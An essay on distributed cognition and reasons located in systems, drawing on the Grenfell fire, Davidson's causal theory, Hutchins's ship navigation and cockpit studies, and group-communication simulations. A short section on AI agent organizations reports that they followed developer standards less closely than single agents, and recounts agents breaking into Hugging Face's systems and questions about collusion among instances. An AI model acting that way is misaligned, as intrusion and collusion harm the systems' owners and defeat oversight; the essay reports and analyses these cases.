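# Distributed Cognition and Reasons Located in Systems Rather Than Individuals

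## What it means to look for reasons in a system

Distributed cognition is an approach in cognitive science that studies thinking as a process spread across people, tools and written records. Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive anthropologist, developed it from fieldwork aboard navy ships in the 1980s. In a typical case, each member of a team does a small part of a calculation, and the team reaches an answer that no member worked out alone. Philosophers of action separately study what it is to do something for a reason and how to tell which reason it was. Both subjects apply when a team, a firm or a group of AI programs does something and no member can give a reason for the result.

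The cladding of Grenfell Tower, a residential block in London, is an example. During a refurbishment, builders covered the tower with aluminum composite panels with cores of polyethylene, a plastic that burns. In 2017 a fire spread rapidly up, down and around the building. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* repeats the chairman's earlier finding that the panels were the principal reason the fire spread this way, because their cores "acted as a source of fuel".

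Several firms played a part in putting the composite panels on Grenfell Tower. The architects, Studio E, had wanted zinc panels, according to Insurance Journal's *Who Is to Blame for Deadly 2017 Grenfell Tower Fire?* (2024), but the composite was chosen largely because of cost. Rydon, the main contractor, could offer a substantial saving because of its relationship with the cladding subcontractor, Harley. The inquiry judged that Harley did not pay enough attention to fire safety at any stage. The fire consultants, Exova, maintained that they had no part in selecting, designing or approving the cladding, and ITV's *Grenfell Tower final report* (2024) reports their lawyer's complaint that the project had frozen them out.

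So each firm can account for its own part. The architects' preference gave way to cost, the contractor offered a saving, and the consultants were absent from the discussion. None of these accounts contains a reason for covering an inhabited tower in combustible material. The firms can still be at fault, even though the decision had no single author. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that many of those involved made errors, at many points, and Inside Housing reported its conclusion that "systematic dishonesty" by the manufacturers was a very significant reason for the deadly cladding.

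### Normative, motivating and explanatory reasons

The word "reason" has already had several meanings in this story. The standard way to separate them is in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), which Maria Alvarez wrote and revised with Jonathan Way in 2024.

A normative reason is a consideration that counts for or against an action, whether or not anyone noticed it. The panels' flammability already counted against fitting them on the day they were ordered. Some philosophers, called perspectivists, hold that a fact bears on what someone ought to do only if that person knows it or is in a position to know it. This restriction becomes awkward when several parties act together. If a manufacturer holds test results that an architect has never seen, the facts are within the group's perspective but outside the architect's.

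A motivating reason is the consideration an agent acted on. The motivating reason for choosing composite over zinc was largely that the composite cost less. A motivating reason can be bad, or even false. Alvarez's example is Othello, who kills Desdemona because he thinks she has been unfaithful. She has not, so nothing counts in favor of killing her, but he still acts on her supposed infidelity.

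An explanatory reason is whatever explains why something was done, whether or not anyone acted in light of it. The manufacturers' dishonesty is an explanatory reason because it helps to explain why the panels ended up on the tower. No designer chose the panels in light of it, and none could have, since a deception works only on people who do not know of it. In Othello's case, the explanatory reason is closer to the reason he acts on. His belief that Desdemona is unfaithful explains the killing, but he is moved by the infidelity itself, because he broods on what he thinks she has done and hardly at all on his own state of mind.

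In ordinary speech, people readily attribute reasons to groups. In an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, Alvarez illustrated the difference between normative and motivating reasons with a government that taxes sugary drinks, perhaps to reduce child obesity, perhaps because some of its members own shares in a low-sugar brand. The revised version instead has a Chancellor impose the tax, and her husband owns the drinks company. The example works equally well either way, but it leaves open whether a government has reasons in the same sense as the Chancellor does.

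### Davidson's causal condition

A person can know that a consideration favors an action without that consideration being their reason for acting. This point is central to Donald Davidson's 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", which opens the collection *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001). Davidson held that whenever someone acts for a reason, they have a favorable attitude toward actions of some kind (wanting to do them, valuing them, or thinking them a duty) and believe that their action is of that kind. He called this pair the primary reason and claimed that it is the cause of the action.

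The argument depends on the word "because". Davidson wrote that someone may have a reason for an action and perform it, "and yet this reason not be the reason why he did it". In the encyclopedia's example, a person vacuums the house early in the morning. She will have no time later, and the noise will also annoy an inconsiderate neighbor. She may recognize both considerations and act on only one. Because both make the vacuuming look sensible from her point of view, we cannot tell from this alone which was her reason. Davidson's answer is that her reason is the one that caused her to vacuum.

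Many of Davidson's contemporaries thought that reasons could not be causes. They argued that causal claims rest on general laws, which people learn by induction, whereas one usually knows why a person acted without knowing any such law. Davidson agreed that explanations by reasons do not essentially involve laws, but denied that this stops them from being causal. Others held that a reason explains an action only by redescribing it, for example by describing a driver's raised arm as a signal. Davidson replied that a driver who has a reason to signal can raise an arm without doing so for that reason. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the debate, Davidson was mainly responsible for overturning the older consensus.

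Davidson also took reasons to be mental states. That is now a minority position, largely because agents in cases like Othello's deliberate about the world and seldom about their own beliefs. The causal condition does not depend on this position. Even if the reason is the consideration itself, we can still ask whether it made a difference to what the agent did. The question is pressing in organizations, which produce many reasons in minutes, memos and press statements, because a recorded reason may fit a decision perfectly and have had no effect on it.

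Davidson also noticed that a reason explains an action only under some descriptions. A man flips a switch to turn on the light and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. This is one action with at least two descriptions, and his wish for light explains it as flipping the switch but not as alerting the prowler. The Grenfell decision has the same form. It has an ordinary motivating reason when described as "taking the cheaper panel", but only explanatory reasons when described as "putting fuel on the walls".

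### From what a person knows to what a team computes

Hutchins came to the subject by accident. In November 1980 he was aboard a U.S. Navy ship to study what the operators of its steam plant knew. After most of a week below the waterline, he went up to the bridge for the last hours of the passage to Seattle, partly for the air. He recorded 61 engine and helm commands there in 75 minutes, but he recalls in *Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995) that the navigation team's work captured his attention. When he began a proper study of navigation in 1984, he was still thinking about the cognition of individuals in their natural setting. He saw how much of it was social only after a first period at sea.

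Researchers in Hutchins's own field, cognitive anthropology, asked what a person has to know to function as a member of a culture, and looked for the answer inside the person. Hutchins thought that this left out skill, tools and other people. He argued by analogy with physical work. How a group divides its labor affects how efficiently it exploits its surroundings, and often gives the group properties quite unlike those of its members. He held that the same must be true of cognitive work, so that groups have cognitive properties nobody could predict from knowing the individuals. Because this is only an analogy, the support for it has to come from observation, above all from his study of how a team fixes a ship's position.

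Hutchins changed the unit of analysis, the thing whose thinking a researcher describes, which can be one person, a person with a tool, or a whole team. He moved it "out beyond the skin of the individual person" and treated the navigation team as a single computational system. He used "computation" to mean the passing of information from one form into another, as when a bearing spoken aloud becomes a line on a chart. This let him describe what happens inside and outside people's heads in the same terms. He made no special commitment about the computations inside individuals, except that they form part of the team's larger computation.

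The choice of unit of analysis affects what an investigator can find. On April 14, 1994, two U.S. Air Force fighters shot down two U.S. Army helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 peacekeepers on board. Almost two years of investigation produced no culprit, according to the publisher's summary of Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire*. Snook, an army officer with a doctorate in organizational behavior, explained the shootdown separately at the level of the individual, the group and the organization. He then added "practical drift", his term for the slow uncoupling of practice from written procedure, which is hard to see by looking at one pilot on one day.

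### Three claims of rising strength

People who take a team as their unit of analysis can mean quite different things by it.

The weakest claim is that a computation is spread over a system. Suppose one clerk in a payroll office multiplies hours by rates, another subtracts tax and a third adds up the columns. The office computes the month's wages, and no clerk has to know the total in advance. This claim assumes only that people can divide mental work as they divide physical work.

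The claim that the system itself thinks is stronger, since it means that the payroll office believes or knows something beyond what its clerks believe and know. The division of work does not establish this, because ledgers and adding machines also take part in the computation, and few people would conclude that the clerks and their ledgers together have a mind. Whether any group has a mind remains in dispute.

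The strongest claim is that the system acts for reasons of its own, which requires the system itself to have a motivating reason. On most accounts an agent must at least believe a consideration in order to act on it, so anyone who says that a firm acted for a reason must explain what it is for a firm to believe something. On Davidson's view the reason must also have caused the action. Many philosophers add that the agent must see the consideration as favoring the action. Their stock example, adapted from Warren Quinn, is a person who turns on a radio simply because he is disposed to, and sees no reason to do it. Although he can think, he does not seem to be acting for a reason. A system might likewise act without seeing anything that favors what it does.

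One can therefore accept the claim about computation and reject the other two. At least three firms took part in selecting the Grenfell cladding, but it does not follow that the firms together believed the panels were safe, or that they collectively had a reason for fitting them. Philosophers who argue that a group can have a reason its members do not share rely on further premises.

### AI agents and the organizations they form

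An AI agent is one running copy of a language model, a large network trained to produce text. The agent has a task or role and can use tools and send messages. An operator can start many agents from one trained network, and each may have different instructions and see different messages. Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act or answer. The transcript is the full record of one agent's inputs, chain of thought, actions and messages.

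Even records this complete, which human organizations rarely leave, may not show why a system acted. A chain of thought may set out a consideration that fits the action, even though something else produced the action. This is the gap Davidson described between having a reason and acting for that reason.

An AI-run organization is a group of agents with different roles that communicate and work toward a common goal, while humans direct few of the individual steps. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with two kinds. One is a consultancy in which managers, specialists and interns email the agents on their contact lists, and a communication director writes the proposal for the client. The other is a software team in which a project manager splits a job into tickets and coders approve one another's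 work.

When such an organization does something that calls for an explanation, we can look in three places. One is a single agent, which may have weighed a consideration somewhere in the transcripts and acted on it, much as a person would. The other agents may then have passed the result along.

Another place to look is the coordination structure, meaning who does which part of the work, who sees what, and who talks to whom, in what order and through which shared records. A consideration can be left out because the agent that would have given it weight never received it. Exova made this kind of complaint about Grenfell. A reason found in the structure is at least explanatory, and whether it can ever be motivating depends on the strongest of the claims above.

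The third place to look for reasons is the shared model, the trained network that many or all of the agents are copies of. The Grenfell firms had nothing comparable. If the network tends to take a certain shortcut, every copy may take it without any communication between them, so what looks like agreement among many agents may be a single disposition that they all share.

An experimenter can separate these by holding one fixed and varying another. Shen and colleagues gave the same tasks to an organization and to a single agent running the same model. In the consultancy tasks, they told the single agent to simulate a deliberation among the members of a consultancy, so that the mere mention of roles would not explain any difference. On average over 12 tasks, the organizations did better on the business goals but followed the model developer's standards of behavior less closely. Both conditions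 used the same model, so the model alone cannot explain the difference. It may still matter a good deal, since another model in the same arrangement might have behaved differently.

Investigators of real incidents face the same choice, but without experimental controls. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, put the number of agents involved in the wider episode at about 1,200, each in its own isolated computing environment. According to The Decoder, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, proposed questions for inquiries into such events, including how an agent's reasoning developed during the incident, whether different instances of the model colluded, and whether the misbehavior stems from particular training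 runs. METR acknowledged that a full investigation of these questions could take weeks or months.

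## How a navigation team and a cockpit crew compute

When land is close, the crew of a large navy ship needs to know the ship's position every few minutes. Hutchins recorded how one crew worked it out in San Diego harbor aboard an amphibious helicopter carrier, which he gave the pseudonym Palau. In open water, one person usually navigates alone. Near port, the calculations may exceed what any individual can manage, and a team takes over (Seifert and Hutchins, 1989, *Learning from Error*).

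Accounts of the team's size differ. Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, a set of reviews of Hutchins's book, put it at up to ten people. The philosopher Olle Blomberg, in *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, counts about five in a slightly simplified account of the same work. According to *The American Practical Navigator*, a standard manual, a civilian navigator must often take and plot the bearings alone, leaving out nonessential steps. The navy's larger team lets several people work at the same time and check one another.

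### One position fix, step by step

A bearing is a direction in degrees, which navigators measure clockwise from north and give as three digits, so 000 is north and 090 is east. If a lighthouse bears 045, it lies northeast of the ship, so the ship is somewhere on a line running southwest from the lighthouse. Navigators call this a line of position. A bearing on a second landmark gives a second line, and the ship is where the two cross. Navigators call this fixing the ship's position, and the Palau's team usually repeated the procedure, known as the fix cycle, every three minutes.

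An invented example shows what each person contributes. A chart gives positions in nautical miles east and north of a church tower, which is at (0,0). A lighthouse stands at (4,0) and a water tank at (2,3). The ship is heading north, and nobody aboard yet knows its exact position.

The team chooses its three landmarks before the cycle begins. Each landmark is marked on the chart with a printed symbol and has a name or description. Two sailors outside, the bearing takers, stand on either side of the ship and match these names or descriptions to real objects on the shore. Each has an alidade, a telescopic sight with a hairline and a scale of degrees that follows the ship's gyrocompass.

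A crew member announces over the phone circuit when to take the bearings. The bearing taker on the left side lines up the hairline with the church tower and reads 315. The bearing taker on the right side reads 045 for the lighthouse, and one of them also reads 000 for the water tank. At this stage the information is the place where a hairline crosses a scale, and only the person at the eyepiece can see it. He does not need to know where the ship is, or even to think of 315 as northwest.

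The bearing taker speaks the three digits into the phone circuit, where others can hear them only while he is speaking. On the bridge, a recorder writes them in the bearing log and repeats them aloud for the plotter beside him. The log preserves the row of numbers, but nobody could tell from it where the ship is without a chart.

The plotter turns the digits back into directions. He uses a hoey, a tool like a protractor, to draw a line through the symbol for the church tower at the bearing of 315. In coordinates this is the line y = −x. The bearing of 045 through the lighthouse gives y = x − 4. The two lines meet where −x = x − 4, so x is 2 and y is −2. The ship is two miles east and two miles south of the church tower. The third line, which runs due south from the water tank, passes through the same point.

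Meanwhile another crew member measures and records the depth of the water. From time to time the team compares the visual fix with radar and other sources. The navigator and his assistant supervise, mainly by inspecting the charts and logs. According to Keller and Bazerman, no person is aware of everything happening at any moment, even though the senior members may understand every job.

The team also plots the ship's expected next position. Suppose the ship makes 10 knots (nautical miles per hour) due north. In three minutes it covers half a nautical mile, so its next position should be (2,−1.5). From there the church tower should bear about 307 and the lighthouse about 053. The projection helps the team prepare for the next round of sightings and check the new bearings. A report of 370 for the tower must be wrong because compass bearings don't go above 360. If the report is 337, the bearing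 is possible, but it differs from the projected one by about 30 degrees.

The conning officer, who is responsible for the ship's movement, uses the finished plot to make decisions. He may order a turn because the ship is half a mile from a shoal. That is an ordinary motivating reason and belongs to one person, although the team made the fact available to him. A bearing taker who is asked why the ship turned may be able to say only that he read a bearing of 315 when he was told to.

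### How the third line exposes a mistake

Two lines are enough to give a position, but they will cross somewhere even if one of them is wrong. The third line is there as a check. Suppose the bearing taker reads 001 for the water tank when the correct bearing is 000. The tank is five miles from the ship, and an error of one degree over five miles shifts the line sideways by

5 × tan 1° ≈ 0.09 nautical miles,

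or about 160 meters. The three lines no longer meet at one point. They enclose a small triangle with a longest side of about 0.17 miles. In practice the lines nearly always form some triangle, since no reading is perfect, and Seifert and Hutchins describe how a bad bearing makes it larger. The plotter does not have to suspect anyone of a mistake, because drawing the lines is enough to make it visible.

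The plotter cannot tell from a large triangle alone which bearing is wrong. A misread tower or lighthouse could have produced the same triangle, so the plotter needs another source, such as the projected position or the depth. The check is also much weaker against an error that all three bearings share. Both alidades take their scales from one gyrocompass, so if the compass is out by one degree, all three lines rotate by the same angle. In the example, the first two lines then cross about 0.07 miles west of the ship's true position, and the third passes within 0.02 miles of that crossing. The triangle is roughly a fifth of its previous size, although the fix is wrong by about 130 meters. If the water tank had stood at (2,2), on the same circle as the ship and the other two landmarks, the three lines would have met at a single point away from the ship's true position.

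So it matters whether the agreeing readings come from separate sources. Three bearings protect the team well against one sailor's slip, and poorly against a fault in the instrument on which they all depend. (A compass that fails outright is another problem, and one such failure forced the Palau's team to reorganize its work.)

### How the team catches errors

Seifert and Hutchins observed navigation teams on several ships and found surprisingly high rates of error. The teams detected and corrected virtually all of the errors, so few showed in the finished positions. This is good evidence that the reliability of a team's output can differ greatly from the reliability of its members. They list four things a person needs to catch an error: access to the mistake or some sign of it, knowledge of what should have happened, spare attention, and a suitable perspective on the task.

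The bearing takers often read numbers as if from a meter, without picturing the directions they represented, so they passed on implausible numbers that they would otherwise have questioned. The plotter had to treat each number as a direction to draw a line, so he noticed errors that had passed through the earlier stages. Seifert and Hutchins suggested changing the bearing takers' equipment to show the full circle of directions instead of a small part of the scale. A sailor might then see that 135 could not be right for something off the bow of a ship heading north.

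The order in which sailors learned the jobs also helped the team trace errors. They began with the simplest jobs, gathering readings, and moved on to recording and plotting. A bearing goes through the same stages during a fix, so the person who received a faulty one had usually once done the job that produced it and could often work out what had gone wrong. Seifert and Hutchins found no sign that anyone had designed this arrangement.

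In one case, a novice had to work out how far west the ship could sail from its noon position and still be back in harbor at four o'clock. He marked off four hours' sailing from the harbor entrance, which put the turning point far out to sea. A more experienced quartermaster saw the marks and objected that a ship that went that far would not be back by four. The correct method is to subtract the time needed to return from the present position from the four hours, then spend half of what is left sailing west. If the harbor were one hour away, the ship could continue west for an hour and a half. The quartermaster could see the novice's reasoning because the novice had marked it on the chart.

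This kind of help depends on people seeing and hearing one another's work. It also takes attention, which is scarce when the workload is high and people make more mistakes. Some ships appoint an evaluator, a qualified navigator who watches the whole process and does none of the calculations. This makes errors more likely to be detected, but the same person could have shared the work and perhaps prevented some of them. In Hutchins's computer simulations of communicating networks, more communication did not always improve the result.

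### Marr's three levels and the movement of representational states

Hutchins described all this as computation using a scheme borrowed from David Marr, a neuroscientist known for his work on vision. Marr distinguished three levels for describing an information-processing system. The computational level concerns what the system works out and what constraints the answer must satisfy. The representational or algorithmic level concerns the forms the information takes and the steps that lead from one form to the next. The implementational level concerns the physical things that carry out the steps.

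At the computational level, the fix in the example consists of finding a position southeast of the church tower and southwest of the lighthouse. The representational level includes three-digit bearings, a scaled chart and the drawing of lines. The implementational level includes sailors, alidades, a phone circuit, pencils and a hoey.

The levels help because the same computation can have very different implementations. Traditional navigators in Micronesia cross long stretches of ocean without charts. They track how islands near their route appear to move against the points where stars rise and set, and they can imagine such an island where none is visible. Hutchins argued that a single computational description covers the constraints on both their work and the navy's, and that the large differences lie at the two lower levels. A civilian navigator working alone also computes the same thing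 as the Palau's team. He draws each line as soon as he takes the bearing, so he doesn't need the phone circuit or the log, but he has to remember the number for a few seconds.

An observer who sees only a correct plotted position therefore cannot tell how many people produced it or which of them could have stopped a mistake, because those are facts about the lower levels.

Hutchins defined computation more fully as the creation, transformation and propagation of representational states. A representational state is a piece of information in a particular form at a particular moment, and propagating it means passing it from one medium (an instrument, a voice, a page) to another. The bearing of the church tower begins as a hairline on a scale, then becomes a spoken number, a written number, the angle of a hoey and finally a pencil line. If nobody makes a mistake, the direction stays the same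 throughout, but how long the information lasts, who can get at it and what they can do with it all change. A written 315 stays available after the spoken one has gone. When two bearings are drawn as pencil lines, a person can see them cross, which is impossible with two numbers in a log.

In a passage that Blomberg quotes, Hutchins wrote that "each transformation is a trivial task for the person who performs it". The steps yield a position only when they happen in the right order, so the arrangement of the team is part of the explanation, along with its members' abilities. If the recorder enters the tower's bearing under the lighthouse, the fix will be wrong even if the sailors make no other mistake.

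Many of the states in this process can be observed directly, which helps anyone trying to explain a result, even though critics object to calling the whole process cognition. An investigator can start with a pencil line and trace it back through the log to the sighting. The spoken number is the hardest part to recover, unless someone recorded it.

### Tools that replace a hard task with an easy one

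Hutchins thought that a person using a tool is usually doing a different task, even though the tool often seems to make them better at the original one.

The plotter's work is a good example. Without a chart, he could find the ship by algebra. If a landmark at (a, b) has the bearing θ, the ship's position (x, y) must satisfy

x cos θ − y sin θ = a cos θ − b sin θ.

To calculate the ship's position from two landmarks, the plotter would have to solve two equations together, every three minutes, while the ship moved. With the chart and the hoey, he instead lines up a straight edge and sees where two pencil marks cross. He does not need to know trigonometry, and the tools do not make him better at it, since he is not doing any. The plotter, the hoey and the chart solve the equations together, and none of them could do so alone.

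Navigators have a similar shortcut for speed. Hutchins discussed this three-minute rule in a 1990 chapter, which AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation* summarizes. A nautical mile is close to 2,000 yards, and three minutes is a twentieth of an hour, so a ship moving at one knot covers about 100 yards in three minutes. A navigator who measures 1,000 yards between two successive fixes only has to drop two zeros to get 10 knots. This avoids the harder task of dividing a distance by a fraction of an hour, because the interval between fixes, the unit of distance and the unit of speed happen to make the conversion factor about 100. If the team took a fix every four minutes, the rule would not work.

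The chart also contains much work that other people did in advance. Surveyors measured where the church tower stands relative to the lighthouse, and chart makers chose a way of drawing the curved earth on flat paper that lets the plotter draw a bearing as a straight line. He relies on this work whenever he draws a line. Hutchins distinguished working out partial results ahead of time from preparing the means of working them out, and a chart contains both kinds of preparation. Its printed positions are results, and its scale and compass rose (a printed circle of directions) are means of getting new ones.

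For this reason Hutchins held that people create their cognitive powers partly by creating the surroundings in which they think. It also means that people who were never aboard can contribute to a fix. If a surveyor charted a lighthouse in the wrong place forty years ago, a fix that uses it today will be wrong, even though everyone on the bridge has good reason to trust the chart.

### How a cockpit keeps track of its speeds

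An airliner's crew has less time than a ship's and depends even more on work done in advance. *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (Hutchins, 1995) examines a task every crew performs before landing, using the McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a midsize jet, as its example.

An airliner's wing is shaped for fast flight. At low speed the airplane stalls, abruptly losing lift and dropping. To fly slowly, the pilots extend slats and flaps, movable surfaces usually at the front and back of the wing. Each setting of these surfaces has a minimum maneuvering speed, which leaves a reasonable margin above the stall speed. The crew cannot extend everything early, because the rushing air puts a heavy load on the surfaces, so they have to extend them close to the minimum speed for the present setting. They also need a reference speed for landing, slow enough for the runway and fast enough to keep control. All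 these speeds depend on the airplane's weight, which changes from flight to flight.

The pilots divide the work. The pilot flying controls the airplane, while the pilot not flying talks to air traffic control, operates the systems and goes through the checklists. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while there is little else to do, the pilot not flying reads the airplane's weight from the fuel panel. In Hutchins's illustration it is 121,600 pounds. He opens a booklet of speed cards, one for each interval of usually 2,000 pounds, at the card for 122,000 pounds, and puts it where both pilots can see it. The card has these values:

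| Flaps and slats | Minimum maneuvering speed (knots) | Landing reference speed (knots) |
|---|---|---|
| Flaps 0, slats in | 227 | |
| Flaps 0, slats out | 177 | |
| Flaps 11 | 155 | |
| Flaps 15 | 152 | |
| Flaps 28 | 142 | 132 |
| Flaps 40 | 137 | 128 |

The weight and the speeds are printed on the same card, so a pilot who finds the right weight has also found the right speeds and has nothing more to calculate.

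The pilot not flying then reads the speeds aloud, and the other pilot reads them back. Each slides four small markers, called speed bugs, around the edge of his own airspeed dial. In the illustration, the bugs are set to 227, 177, 152 and 128 knots. A fifth marker inside the dial, the "salmon bug" (named for its orange color), shows the speed the crew has set as the target for the automatic systems. Both pilots use it as their reference on the final approach.

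Ten or fifteen minutes later the airplane slows down, and the needle moves around the dial toward the first bug. The pilot flying calls for the next setting by name. The pilot not flying checks that the speed is suitable and moves a handle to the matching label, which extends the slats or flaps. By now both pilots see the dial as a set of regions rather than a row of numbers, with one region for each wing setting and a danger zone below the last bug. They can tell what to do next from the needle's position alone.

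During the final approach the pilots compare their speed bugs with each other's and with the speed card, and each confirms aloud that his own are "set and cross-checked". At 500 feet above the airfield the pilot not flying might call "Five hundred feet, plus four, seven down", meaning that the plane is four knots above the target speed and descending at 700 feet per minute. After that he calls out any difference of more than five knots from the target speed. The pilot flying is busy looking at the runway and his other instruments, so it helps him to hear the speed.

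The pilot not flying can find this difference without subtracting. The base of the salmon bug is about ten knots wide on the relevant part of the scale, so if the needle points at any part of the bug, the speed is within five knots of the target. Hutchins asked the engineer who had written the specifications for the dial on another airliner, the Boeing 757/767, and learned that they did not state the width of the base. The engineers had drawn it to be easy to find without covering more than one large mark on the scale, and pilots had come to use the resulting width to measure speed differences.

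### What the pilots need not remember

Hutchins used "memory" to mean a state that the crew creates inside the cockpit, keeps, and later uses to organize its actions. By this definition, the memory for speeds is held in several places for different lengths of time. The booklet lists the speeds for each weight for as long as the airplane is in service. The open card records the choice of weight for this flight, and the bugs mark the speeds for this approach. Spoken numbers are gone at once. The pilots may also remember the speeds in the ordinary way, but Hutchins could not tell from observation how well or for how long.

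The pilots do not need to know which weights are in the booklet. Once the bugs are set, they do not need to remember the speeds or even read the numbers beside the bugs. They do have to remember which wing setting goes with each bug, because the dial does not label the settings. They must also remember a number for the few seconds it takes to set a bug, and Hutchins notes that swapping two digits is probably the most common mistake at this step.

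Setting speed bugs lets a pilot judge whether two things on a dial are close together instead of recalling and comparing numbers. Pilots and engineers usually call the bugs a memory aid, but Hutchins disagreed because the pilot's own memory is no better after setting them. In his words, the memory function "is now a property of a larger system". This claim is about where the work gets done, so it does not require the cockpit to experience remembering. The details of the procedure support it well.

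The crew can check the cockpit's records against one another, but not all of these checks are independent. If the pilot not flying opens the booklet at the wrong weight, all the speeds he gets will be wrong but consistent with one another. He reads them aloud, both pilots set them, and both can truthfully confirm that the bugs match each other and the card. As with the faulty gyrocompass, the readings agree because they come from the same source. To catch the mistake, someone has to compare the card with the fuel panel a few inches above it, or notice that the speeds are unusual for such a load. Hutchins points out that the layout makes it easy to compare the card with the panel. Whether a crew does so may depend on how much time they have and whether they feel things are going well.

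The bugs also separate an action from the consideration that favors it. The normative reason for extending the slats at 227 knots is that, at this weight, the wing would soon come too close to a stall. The pilot flying knows this in general, but at that moment he responds to a needle approaching a marker. If someone has set the marker wrongly, he will call for the slats at the wrong speed for what looks like the right reason. He could sincerely explain his action to an investigator, but the investigator would also need to check the card.

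Hutchins warned that his account is somewhat stylized. He took the procedures from an airline's operations manual and left out extended examples because the technical detail would overwhelm readers who do not fly. He also had experience as a pilot and had observed more than 100 flights from the cockpit, and the crew computed and set the speeds on every one. The paper is therefore strong evidence of how the arrangement works when crews follow it, but weaker evidence of how often it fails. Hutchins acknowledged that crews sometimes miss the step, occasionally with fatal results.

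In "Distributed Cognition in an Airline Cockpit" (1996), Hutchins and Tove Klausen analyzed a recording of three airline pilots in a flight simulator asking air traffic control for permission to climb. They traced the request and the replies through speech, radio and instrument settings. The pilots often needed only very brief messages, because their training gave them similar expectations about what should come next and each could see and hear some of what the others were doing. These expectations are much harder to observe than a card or a marker, so the researchers had to infer them from how the pilots responded to one another.

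### Mapping other workplaces

Researchers have since studied many other teams in this way. Blomberg lists a telephone hotline, a group of programmers, a neuroscience laboratory, an engineering company and a trauma resuscitation team. He also cites two researchers in human-computer interaction, Victor Kaptelinin and Bonnie Nardi, who think the approach works best for highly structured systems with an overall goal. A navigation team's goal is to know where the ship is. In a company whose departments have different goals, it is harder to say what problem the whole company is solving, and therefore which step went wrong.

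*Career Trajectory Through Different Roles*, a page from a collection of workplace studies, describes the Palau's team under fixed headings so that it can be compared with other workplaces. The headings include how the team is arranged, how it represents its activity, how the space is laid out and how people coordinate. The page notes that the team's records linked a reading to a role but did not state who was performing the role, which matters to anyone reconstructing a decision. Senior sailors sometimes took over a junior's task, and then only the people involved knew who had done it. Each new reading on a gauge also replaced the one before, while the position on the chart remained. The sailors kept the records to steer the ship, and they were good enough for that.

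Dominic Furniss and Ann Blandford developed a more systematic method called DiCoT, short for Distributed Cognition for Teamwork. An analyst using it models a workplace's physical layout, information flow and artifacts separately, and examines each model using principles from the distributed cognition literature. In a 2006 study they applied it to the control room of the London Ambulance Service. An allocator there received information from several channels and decided which ambulance to send. Colleagues who handled the telephones and the radio acted as a buffer, since they could hold a message until the allocator was free.

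Furniss and Blandford used their models to find weak points in the existing system and to think through the effects of changing it. The buffer shows why this is worth doing before a redesign. Suppose a new system sent every radio message straight to the allocator's screen. The colleague who had buffered the messages would no longer judge when one could wait, and an urgent message might sit unread among the others when the allocator chose an ambulance. This could happen even though the allocator had more information and nobody's formal responsibilities had changed.

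## How communication patterns shape what a group concludes

In a navigation team, a bearing travels along a fixed route from the telescope to the log to the chart, and nobody asks the bearing taker where he thinks the ship is. In juries and hiring committees, however, each member forms a view of the whole question and tells the others, so the conclusion can depend on who hears from whom, and how early.

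Hutchins concluded from computer simulations that more communication does not always make a group do better, though people often assume it does. He described the simulations in a 1991 chapter, "The Social Organization of Distributed Cognition", and again in the fifth chapter of *Cognition in the Wild*.

### Hutchins's simulated groups

Each member of a simulated group is a small network that interprets an event. Its units stand for claims about the event, and a unit's activation represents how strongly the member accepts the claim. Suppose a sailor on watch sees the lights of another vessel at night. It could be a small fishing boat moving away or a large ship approaching. "It is small" and "it is moving away" belong to the same interpretation, so the links between them are positive. "It is moving away" and "it is approaching" exclude each other, so the link between them is negative.

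Researchers call this a constraint satisfaction network. In its usual form, the network repeatedly adds up everything acting on each unit:

input = sum of (link strength × activation of the linked unit) + evidence from outside.

Positive input raises a unit's activation and negative input lowers it, within fixed limits. Claims that fit together strengthen one another and suppress their rivals, so the network usually settles on one whole interpretation. To change that interpretation, contrary evidence then has to outweigh the support that the accepted claims give one another. The network therefore shows confirmation bias, a tendency to discount evidence against an interpretation it has already reached.

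*The Commonsense Architecture of Group Intelligence* (Hutchins, 2020), a blog's selection of passages from the chapter, lists three things that determine the state an isolated network settles into: its internal links, the evidence it can get and its initial activation. Communication adds links between members, so one member's confidence in a claim affects another's confidence in the same claim. Hutchins could then vary who was linked to whom, how persuasive the links were and when communication began.

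### Why early, strong links increase confirmation bias

When the simulated members communicated from the beginning, the group usually showed more extreme confirmation bias than isolated members did. In *Exploring the Dynamics of Collective Cognition Using a Computational Model*, Smart, Sycara and Richardson explain that pressure to reach a shared interpretation often led members to give too little weight to outside evidence.

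A much simpler model with invented numbers shows how this happens. Let x be a sailor's leaning, from −1 (certain that a ship is approaching) to +1 (certain that a fishing boat is moving away). At each step x changes by

0.2x + e + p × (the average leaning of the others).

The term 0.2x represents the sailor's own tendency to build on what he already thinks, e is the evidence, and p is the persuasiveness of the others. Three sailors start at 0.2, slightly favoring the interpretation that they see a fishing boat. A ship is actually approaching, and the evidence favors this at every step (e = −0.1).

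If the sailors don't communicate, p is 0 and each leaning changes by 0.04 − 0.1 = −0.06. It falls to 0.14, then keeps falling until each sailor is correctly certain that a ship is approaching. If they communicate from the start with p = 0.4, the first change is 0.04 − 0.1 + 0.08 = +0.02. Their leanings rise to 0.22 and keep rising until all three are wrongly certain of the fishing boat, even though they have the same evidence as before.

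When the sailors start communicating matters as much as the strength of the links between them. If they wait a single step before they speak, their leanings have by then fallen to 0.14. The next change is 0.028 − 0.1 + 0.056 = −0.016, so the group moves toward the right answer, and communication soon speeds it up. Once a sailor is certain that he sees a fishing boat, contrary evidence must be stronger than 0.2 to shift him if he is alone, and stronger than 0.6 if he is in the communicating group.

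The others' agreement misleads each sailor because they all started from the same weak impression. Similarly, if two pilots set their speed bugs from the same wrong card, their dials will match, but the match is no evidence that either is right. The sailors' agreement also grows as they talk, while the bugs stay where the pilots set them.

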